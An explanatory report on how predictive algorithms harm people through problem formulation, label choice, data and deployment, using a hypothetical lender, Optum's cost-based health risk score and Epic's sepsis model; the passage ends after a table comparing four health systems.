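# How AI systems cause harm through problem formulation, data choices and unforeseen effects of deployment

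## How a goal becomes an AI system and where harm can enter

Many AI systems make predictions about people. Banks use them to estimate who will repay a loan, and hospitals to estimate which patients will get worse. Developers build most of these systems with machine learning rather than writing the rules by hand. They gather past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure fits a mathematical function, called the model, that links the facts of each case to its outcome. They can then use the model to predict outcomes for new people.

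Harm from AI systems often starts outside the training procedure. Before training, someone has to choose the data and turn a broad goal into a specific quantity for the system to predict or maximise, a step researchers call problem formulation. A model can predict its quantity accurately and still hurt people if the quantity was a bad choice, as happened when a US health-care algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Other harm appears only in deployment, when a system is used on real people or real decisions. Staff rely on the output more or less than the developers expected, people change their behaviour in response, and the resulting records may become the data for the next version.

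### From a goal to a loan decision

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, explain the process with an invented lender that wants software to help it approve loans. The lender is looking for creditworthy applicants. Creditworthiness is a construct, something one cares about but cannot measure directly. It is also rather artificial. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, note that the concept arose as a way to decide whom to lend to, and that it is not a trait people simply have or lack.

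So the lender needs a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the construct, such as whether past borrowers paid on time. To train a model, it must then turn the proxy into a label, the outcome that is recorded for each past case and that the model learns to predict. In US Federal Reserve data that Barocas and colleagues analyse, the label marks anyone who, within a set period, fell 90 days or more behind on at least one account or acquired a new debt-collection account or public record item. Someone chose the 90-day limit, and a 60-day limit would mark more people as failures. Under either limit, a borrower who fell behind after losing a job but later paid in full gets the same label as one who never paid.

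Past decisions by loan officers would make an easier label, since every lender has plenty of them. But a model trained on those decisions predicts what officers would do, which may have little to do with whether borrowers repay. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the student lender Earnest Operations had trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". Earnest settled, so this remains an allegation.

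The lender also has to decide whose records to use. It might sample residents of its state, past loan applicants or people with credit cards, and each choice leaves out different people. Repayment records exist only for people whom some lender has approved before.

If Suresh and Guttag's lender has 1,000 records, it might train on 600, use 100 to compare versions of the model, and hold back 300 for a final test. The finished model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the lender picks a cut-off. Barocas and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that a default costs a lender six times what a repaid loan earns. The lender would then break even when the risk of default is one in seven, so it would refuse anyone whose risk is above about 14 per cent. This calculation leaves out the harm to applicants who are refused but would have repaid. Finally, a loan officer may see the score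 on a screen, perhaps as "low risk", "unsure" or "high risk", and decide whether to make the loan.

### How one company chose its target

Real projects do not run in this order. Passi and Barocas's *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) draws on six months of fieldwork in 2017 at a large US e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist and conducted more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

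Staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some looked at a person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the car the person wanted in stock. They settled on financeability, so a good lead for a dealer was a person that dealer would finance. The task became matching people to dealers, with dealers' past decisions as the label. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the rest had little incentive to start. Although the company had processed close to two million leads that year, it could not build the label it wanted.

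The team fell back on credit scores. US law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, but the company had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads and hoped to predict the rest. The ranges overlapped, since one supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500. A score above 500 was widely believed in the market to greatly improve a person's chance of approval, so business analysts suggested simply predicting whether each person's score was above or below 500. But a great many people were in the 476–525 range, which included scores on both sides of the threshold, and the models did little better than chance at classifying them. Free tax data by zip code did not help, and the team could not tell whether paid data would help without buying it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

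The substitutions looked like small technical repairs, but together they changed who might get an offer. Under the matching plan, most people would have gone to the dealer most likely to finance them. Under the cut-off, people below 500 might never have reached a dealer. Passi and Barocas decline to call the matching plan fairer, because it would also have copied dealers' past prejudices, while a common cut-off might have brought dealers the kind of customer they used to ignore. Reasonable people could disagree about which was fairer, but nobody at CarCorp explicitly debated it. The cost of data, the needs of the business and the limits of the algorithms shaped the target far more than anyone's moral views. The 500 line came up as a way to tidy inconsistent ranges, so staff understandably did not treat it as a decision about who deserves a loan offer.

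This was one project at one firm, and it never reached customers, so it is evidence about how targets come about, not the harm they do. However, Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects, and Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, heard comparable accounts from 15 data scientists in education and health care. Their interviewees were often more willing to compromise on whether a target captured the right thing than on how well a model could predict it, plausibly because predictive performance is measured by a single number. One of them, who was modelling complications of diabetes, switched the target from heart disease to kidney function after finding heart disease hard to predict. That project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee would have been stricter with a clinical tool.

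### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag dislike the phrase "biased data", since it treats data as a given and hides the decisions behind it. They distinguish seven sources of harm instead, which can overlap. Applied to the lender, they look like this:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe leads to a harmful model | Past discrimination left some groups poorer, and the model rates them as riskier |
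| Representation bias | The sample has too few of some of the people who will face the system | Hardly any records come from recent immigrants |
| Measurement bias | Features or labels reflect the construct poorly, or unequally across groups | One branch records late payments more strictly than the rest |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same facts mean different things | Irregular income is a warning sign in a clerk and normal in a farmer |
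| Learning bias | Choices in training widen gaps in performance | Developers shrink the model, and it keeps only the commonest patterns |
| Evaluation bias | The test data or the metric do not reflect the people who will face the system | A test on small-business loans clears a model for student loans |
| Deployment bias | Actual use departs from the problem the developers set out to solve | Officers treat an advisory score as a verdict |

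They also describe this process formally, as a chain of functions. X stands for the relevant facts about people (such as their real financial position) and Y for the real outcome (such as creditworthiness), across a target population of N people.

- The sampling function *s* draws a development sample of n people from the N.
- The function *r* turns X into recorded features X′, and *t* turns Y into recorded labels Y′.
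- Training produces *f*, which maps X′ to Y′. The developers would have liked a function from X to Y.
- The function *k* computes a measure of quality from *f* and a set of test cases, which may come from a separate round of sampling and measurement.
- The function *h* produces the real decision d from the model, a new applicant x and the surrounding circumstances z, so that d = h(f, x, z). At the lender, *h* is largely the loan officer.

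Historical bias lies in X and Y themselves. Representation bias comes from the choice of population or from *s*, and measurement bias comes from *r* and *t*. Aggregation and learning bias come from *f*, evaluation bias from *k* or the test cases, and deployment bias from *h*.

The notation helps identify which fixes could work. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that it was trained on too few examples of women, so she adds more and retrains it, and the model improves. A colleague builds a model that rates job applicants from their résumés, trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. The model rates women too low, and adding many more women to the data makes no difference. Both of them changed *s*, which was the problem only in the medical case. The hiring model's problem was in *t*, the human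 ratings. The added résumés had been rated in the same way, so more data only made the model reproduce the raters' prejudice more closely.

Suresh and Guttag note that fixing the sample helps only if the measurements are sound, and this applies even to the heart-attack repair. If doctors had overlooked some women's heart attacks, the records would list those women as healthy. A model trained on extra records would then learn to overlook such cases too, and the researcher would count each one as a correct prediction when calculating the error rate. CarCorp's search for outside data had a related weakness. Better data might have improved the prediction of who scored above 500, but it could not have made that score a better measure of whether a dealer would lend.

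Other sources of harm need different remedies. Developers can address measurement bias by changing how they record features and labels. Collecting more data will probably not fix historical bias, though a sample that deliberately over-represents some cases may help. Deployment bias is harder to address because institutions and habits determine *h*, and sometimes the sensible course is not to deploy the system.

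### What a test set can and cannot measure

Suppose the lender's model flags applicants it predicts will default, and the lender tests it on the 300 records it held back. The counts are invented.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 248 | 260 |
| Total | 30 | 270 | 300 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, here 18 of 30, or 60 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 18 of 40, or 45 per cent. Plain accuracy is misleading when the outcome is rare. This model is right about 266 people, or 89 per cent, but a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 270.

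AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank people, before anyone sets a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer. The table gives 30 × 270 = 8,100 such pairs, and if the defaulter scores higher in 6,480 of them, the AUROC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Barocas and colleagues, discussing models that score families for the risk of child abuse, put typical values in practice between 0.7 and 0.8. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees used 0.7 as the minimum for continuing with a project.

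Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual outcomes. If the model's average predicted risk is 10 per cent, it exactly matches the 30 defaults among 300 applicants, but the model may still be miscalibrated within groups. For example, it might predict 10 per cent both for 200 city applicants, of whom 14 default, and for 100 rural applicants, of whom 16 default. It would then overstate the risk for city applicants and understate it for rural ones, and the two errors would cancel out in the overall average.

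All of these measures compare predictions with the recorded label Y′. Suppose 10 of the 30 recorded defaulters had in fact paid, through a money-transfer service whose payments the lender's software failed to register. The training records contain the same error, so the model has learned to flag people who use that service, and it flags all 10. The test counts these as 10 correct predictions. With correct labels, sensitivity would be 8 of 20, or 40 per cent, and positive predictive value 8 of 40, or 20 per cent. The error can't be detected from the 300 records alone, and a model that matched the labels perfectly would still wrongly flag all 10. Discussing systems that use arrests as a proxy for crime, Passi and Barocas write that when training and test data share a labelling fault, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". Finding the error requires outside information,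 which in this case could come from asking the borrowers.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a partial check of whether a model predicts something it should not, such as race, as well as it predicts its legitimate targets. The method recalibrates the scores separately for each outcome, so that differences in how common the outcomes are do not distort the comparison, and then compares the prediction errors. A model is assumed to fail unless there is strong evidence that its errors are larger for race than for the legitimate outcomes.

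Coston tried this on a model that used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.22 with first-year grades, 0.39 with race and almost none with gender. It passed the check for gender but not for race. Not passing is inconclusive because a small sample can cause it, and 93 per cent of the people in these data were white. The check also requires someone to name the suspect variable beforehand, which at the imaginary lender would have meant thinking of the money-transfer service.

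Test sets can also mislead because of who is in them. Developers usually split one body of records in two, and as Barocas and colleagues point out, the halves resemble each other much more than they resemble the people who come later. Another of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees had a model meant to flag clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. It predicted test results well, but the interviewee realised that the patients with test results had already looked ill to a doctor, while the model would run on everyone who came in. The team found no way round this and dropped the project. The flaw did not show in the accuracy figures, and it was found before release because someone thought about where the records came from.

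### Individual harm, societal effects and assessment before release

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm. If a lender wrongly refuses an applicant because of skin colour, that applicant suffers an individual harm. The harms to all applicants treated this way together form a collective harm. Societal harm also affects people who never applied for a loan, since everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally. The broader term "societal effect" covers any effect on groups, institutions or shared conditions that nobody could see in one user's case.

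People often do not notice even the individual harm. Smuha points to the systems' opacity, and adds that someone who does notice may find the loss too small to justify legal action. In the Earnest case, for example, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the company's models used the average default rate of an applicant's college, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A single refused applicant could hardly have detected that pattern, and the office alleged that the company also sent inaccurate refusal notices. It further alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups.

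Some societal effects would also escape a test of that sort, because no single system causes them. If ten lenders adopt similar scores, an applicant misjudged by one may be refused by all ten, even though each lender has acted lawfully. Heidi Lund, a trade policy adviser at Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues in the board's *Collective Societal Risks* that EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and so miss the cumulative effects of lawful systems. Smuha proposes measures borrowed from environmental law: compulsory impact assessments open to public comment, followed by public monitoring.

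Pre-deployment assessment includes any test, audit or impact study done before a system affects real decisions or users, not only a test on held-back records. Examples are a review of the problem formulation, a comparison of results across groups, a check like Coston's and a consultation with the people concerned. Another is the silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but the decision-makers don't see its output. A silent trial would show the lender how the model performs on this month's applicants, but it would show nothing about *h*, because the loan officers never see a score. To learn how they respond, the lender needs a pilot, which is limited real use with measured results before a decision on full use. Applicants in a pilot already bear the consequences.

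## A US health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated long-term illnesses. Patients in these programmes get dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor, which are meant to keep illnesses such as diabetes under control and patients out of hospital. The programmes are expensive and places are limited, so health systems rely on software to find the patients who would benefit most.

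One widely used product scores patients by predicting how much their care will cost over the following year. It bases the score on a year of insurance claims, which record each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It does not use race. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's division Optum, and KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) put its reach at 100 million people.

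In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the product at a large academic hospital. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, the hospital's system automatically identified them for enrolment. It referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received some background information and considered whether the programme would help.

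### Why cost looked like a good target

Insurance databases record cost but not health need. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that cost is a very efficient summary of a person's needs, available in many data sets and usable without cleaning. Sicker people do need and receive more care on average, so they tend to cost more. The programme was also partly meant to save money, and hospitals had their own reason to want a forecast of spending because their contracts made them bear some of the financial risk of their patients' care.

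Predicting cost was also standard practice in the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost. Guerdan and colleagues call the reuse of an earlier project's target "piggybacking". One of their interviewees, working on university admissions, suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0 because other teams had used that target. With such a precedent, a team can easily justify a target without asking whether it suits the purpose.

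Even a hospital that only wanted to save money would have had reason to predict avoidable costs, those from emergency visits and hospital stays, rather than total costs. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management reduces spending mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

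The researchers had the algorithm's scores, the insurance claims used to calculate them, and the clinical records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, from 2013 to 2015. They also knew what the algorithm had been trained to predict. Outsiders rarely get this much access to a commercial product.

Their test compares patients with the same score. If R is the score and Y is some outcome, the score is unbiased with respect to Y when

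E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

that is, when Black and white patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. This is a form of calibration, and the answer depends on which outcome one puts in for Y.

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar health-care costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Clinical measurements also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, less well controlled diabetes, and worse kidney failure and anaemia.

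Both results can hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the difference was $1,801 a year, and it was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Comparing averages would have hidden this gap, because Black patients had more illness to treat and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540). They also had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

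The study doesn't establish why the spending gap exists. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients can still struggle to get transport or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also discuss discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system, and cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

To gauge the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a correction by replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast for a redesigned product, because the simulation used patients' actual illness, which no model has in advance, and only swapped white patients for Black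 ones.

### A perfect cost model and three patients

A hypothetical example shows why predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. Suppose each chronic condition calls for $3,000 of care a year, and patient B, who works shifts and lives far from the clinic, gets only two-thirds of the care needed. Suppose also that the model predicts everyone's cost exactly.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Share of needed care received | Predicted and actual cost |
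|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | All | $12,000 |
| B | 4 | Two-thirds | $8,000 |
| C | 3 | All | $9,000 |

If the programme has two places, A and C get them. B comes last, despite being as ill as A and sicker than C. The prediction error is zero for every patient, and therefore for every group, so more training or more data of the same kind would not change the ranking. Obermeyer and colleagues make the general point that when one group generates lower costs at the same level of illness, an accurate prediction of cost is necessarily biased on health.

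### What happened when the researchers changed the label

They then trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital data, again without race, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. For the 3 per cent of test patients whom each model ranked highest, the table shows their share of each outcome and the percentage who were Black.

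| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The total-cost model here is a new one, so its Black share of 14.1 per cent need not match the commercial product's 17.7. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled that share. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which is a real loss to an organisation concerned with total spending. But the model was almost as good at finding patients with high avoidable costs (18.2 against 18.7 per cent), which are the costs the programme can reduce.

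*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a later work by some of the same researchers, calls this problem "label choice bias". The term describes a mismatch between the ideal target, which the algorithm should predict, and the biased proxy it actually predicts.

Doctors had a say over most referred patients but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each level of the score, at the same rates, would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference may well be due to chance (reported p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each level would have given 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so these figures don't isolate the doctors' judgement, but there is no sign that it made up for the choice to predict cost.

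### The sickest patients may not benefit most

The programme is meant for the patients it would help most, and its developers assumed that those are the patients with the greatest needs. Selecting patients by a better measure of illness would still rely on this causal assumption. The benefit to a patient is the difference between what would happen with the programme and without it, and a forecast of illness estimates only one of those outcomes.

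Suppose one patient will have three hospital stays next year with or without the programme, while another will have two without it and none with it. A perfect forecast of hospital stays under ordinary care ranks the first patient higher, although the programme would prevent stays only for the second. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, give practical reasons to look beyond the score. A high score may come from a single very severe condition, such as haemophilia, or from several interacting ones, and some patients already have their conditions under control.

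Obermeyer and colleagues state this assumption openly but do not test it. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme, so a test would have to compare groups, ideally by offering places at random to patients with similar scores. Their results show that the algorithm misidentified who was ill, but not how much the patients who were not selected would have gained from a place.

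### Which check would have found the fault before release

The algorithm would have passed the usual tests. It predicted cost well for both Black and white patients, and its developers had left race out of the inputs. Coston's check, which tests whether a model predicts race as well as it predicts its legitimate targets, would probably have found no problem either, because the scores differed little between the two groups. The average percentile was 52 for Black patients and 50 for white patients.

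Comparing the score with a second outcome would have exposed the problem. In the method from Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook, the tester first writes down the ideal target and the actual target. The tester then ranks patients by score, plots a measure of the ideal target at each score level separately for each group, and checks for a gap between groups at the threshold where decisions are made. Since no single variable captures health need, the playbook recommends repeating the plot with several measures, such as blood pressure and kidney function.

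This test requires an outcome other than the label, and data on race even though the model doesn't use race. Where those data are missing, the playbook suggests estimating race from surnames and addresses, which works better for groups than for individuals. A hospital that bought the product could have run the test on its own patients, because finding a gap requires the model's scores but not access to the model itself. Explaining the gap requires knowing what label the model was trained to predict, and fixing it usually requires someone who can retrain the model.

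The second outcome can itself be biased. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) work out when the comparison can be trusted. If the second measure is a consequence of true need, and group membership affects it only through that need, then groups with the same algorithm score that differ on the second measure also differ in true need. Without further assumptions, similar results on the second measure don't rule out a difference in true need, because a noisy measure can hide it. They also warn that improving a model's calibration on a biased label, for example by fitting a separate model for each group, can directly create unfairness in the true outcome.

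A count of chronic conditions doesn't quite meet their requirement, because people who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis among the common sources of biased medical labels. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, as is likely, the true gap was larger than the one the researchers measured.

The manufacturer could very likely have discovered the fault before release. It later repeated the analysis on its own national data, so it evidently had, or could get, the data required for the test. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need. Anyone who knew this and recognized that the algorithm used cost as a proxy for illness could have suspected the problem before running any test.

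### What the manufacturer and the industry did

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it checked their results on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that data set had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. This cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to develop a better version together for a future round of development, with the researchers unpaid.

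The company was more defensive in public. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune, UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study had also found that it predicted cost well. UnitedHealth also said the product used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care. Eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American.

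The researchers later worked with dozens of organisations, including insurers and hospitals. They report in the playbook that label choice bias was far more common in the algorithms they saw than bias from unrepresentative training data, though this finding comes from work with partners who wanted help, not from a survey. In one emergency department, staff ranked arriving patients partly by how many resources each was likely to use. Doctors and nurses listed critical conditions they would not want to miss, and checking the existing method against this list showed that it caught those conditions much better in white patients. Another partner wanted to find people with high blood sugar. Treating untested patients as healthy would have hidden those who never see a doctor, so the partner trained its model only on people with test results and planned to send home testing kits to the untested people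 with the highest predicted risk.

Two other cost models showed little or no racial gap in illness among patients with the highest scores. Rode and Leida, of the actuarial firm Milliman, tested two of the firm's own models on records from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. They compared 135,247 Black patients with the same number of white patients of similar ages. In the top 3 per cent of scores on one model, white patients had an average of 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients 21.5. On the other model, both groups averaged 22.1. Rode and Leida suggest that their models did better partly because the inputs exclude past spending.

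The three invented patients show how that could work. Suppose that at every level of illness, half of patients get all the care they need and the other half get two-thirds of it. A model that used only the number of conditions would predict the average cost at each level of illness, which is $10,000 for A and B and $7,500 for C. Its predictions would be wrong for all three patients, but it would give the places to A and B, the two sickest.

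But Rode and Leida's figures allow a simpler explanation. In the matched sample, care cost $978 a month for Black patients and $915 for white patients, and the two groups had almost the same number of chronic conditions (9.4 and 9.3). At least on average, these data lacked the spending gap that had misled the Optum score, so a model that did use past spending might have passed too. The test also relied on diagnoses in insurance claims, without laboratory results, so it could not detect illness that no doctor had recorded.

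### Recent work on choosing and checking labels

The playbook advises developers to worry more about the target than the inputs, on the grounds that a biased target produces a biased model whatever the inputs are. This is good advice for most projects but probably too strong as a rule, since limiting the inputs can sometimes keep a model from learning the bias in its labels. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) builds on a related idea by describing each case in terms of criteria that experts chose for their relevance to the real goal, and predicting from that description. This method is most useful when no better label is available, but it depends on the experts choosing the right criteria.

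Removing a sensitive trait statistically looks less promising. Coston retrained the law-school model with a technique designed to remove information about race. The correlation between the model's scores and race fell by about three-quarters, but the model still did not pass the check for race, and its scores also became less correlated with first-year grades. When a model keeps failing on a large sample, Coston recommends returning to the problem formulation and warns against adjusting the model until it happens to pass.

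Tools that train models quickly may make people more likely to choose poor labels. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, asked 48 people to choose a proxy for a goal that the data did not record directly, using software that could quickly train and score a model for each candidate. The software helped them explore more options, but it also led them to favour targets that were easy to predict, even those that had little to do with the goal. People chose better when the software also showed an estimate of how relevant each target was. The tasks were simulated, so the size of the effect in real projects is uncertain.

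## A hospital sepsis model and the choice of what counts as sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. It plays a part in about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive. But early sepsis is hard to recognise. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain about sepsis afterwards, but "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear".

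Hospitals would therefore like software to monitor every patient's records and warn staff of possible sepsis. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which released a model for this in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Unlike the algorithm that predicted cost, this model was meant to predict an illness. Its developers still had to choose a proxy and a starting time, because no single entry in a patient's record settles who had sepsis or when it began.

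### How Epic built the first version

Epic trained the model, a logistic regression, on about 405,000 patient visits or stays from three health systems. The model gives a fixed weight to each recorded fact about a patient, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medicines. It adds up the weights and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital used 6.

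Epic used billing codes as the label, so a patient counted as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it. Billing codes are easy to obtain, but Singh pointed out that hospitals and departments bill differently. Epic also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs.

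### The test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital. They used a label closer to US health agencies' definitions of sepsis, which are based on clinical signs such as organ dysfunction, and found sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC, which measures how well its scores rank patients, was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

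At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 6,971 patients, or 18 per cent of the total, but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis, or 67 per cent. It caught the other 843, so about 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had already given 660 of the 843 timely antibiotics. An alert might have helped the remaining 183, or one in every 38 patients flagged.

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", but doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among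 Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic also rejected the complaint that the model was secret, saying customers can see its full formula.

The point about the 183 patients is fair, but the argument about the threshold is weaker. A threshold of six was within Epic's own range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so changing the threshold could not have raised the 0.63. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

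### How doctors' suspicions leak into the score

Suppose a doctor examines a feverish, confused patient at 10:00, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics at 10:20. The model's next score, at 10:30, is high because antibiotics are one of its inputs. At 11:15 a laboratory result shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who takes the highest score before 11:15 will record a correct warning 45 minutes ahead, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the model produced that score.

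A model that relies on doctors' antibiotic orders could perform very well without any medical knowledge. Imagine 100 patients, 10 of whom have sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics for 8 of those 10 and for 4 of the other 90. A model that gives a score of 1 to everyone with an antibiotic order and 0 to everyone else has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, a positive predictive value of 67 per cent (8 of 12) and an AUROC of 0.88, counting ties as half. Before the doctors place their orders, every patient scores 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. The model never flags the two patients with sepsis whom the doctors overlook, although they most need an alert.

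Researchers call this label leakage, where an input reveals the answer. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect on the first version of Epic's model, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) as a sign that clinicians had recognised the problem. In 85 per cent of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

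| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before both the criteria and the first sepsis-related order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. When each clinical action was considered separately, ordering blood cultures made the most difference. The AUROC was 0.53 when only predictions made before the culture order were counted, and 0.61 when only those made before fluids were counted. This suggests that removing antibiotics from the inputs might not have been enough to keep doctors' suspicions out of the predictions. For instance, a laboratory result exists only because someone ordered the test, so even a normal result can reflect a doctor's suspicion.

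Leakage explains only part of the fall, because the model also has less data early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sepsis-related order, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so a good part of Epic's loss may reflect how hard early prediction is.

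Epic could very likely have run this test before release. The test requires the times of the scores and the antibiotic orders, and the model already used records of those orders as an input. It is less clear how much harm the fault did, because the Michigan studies did not count injured patients. Staff could plausibly stop paying attention to alerts, give antibiotics to people who don't need them, or feel reassured about a patient the model has missed.

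### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had retrained and deployed the new version. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

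| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first sepsis-related order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
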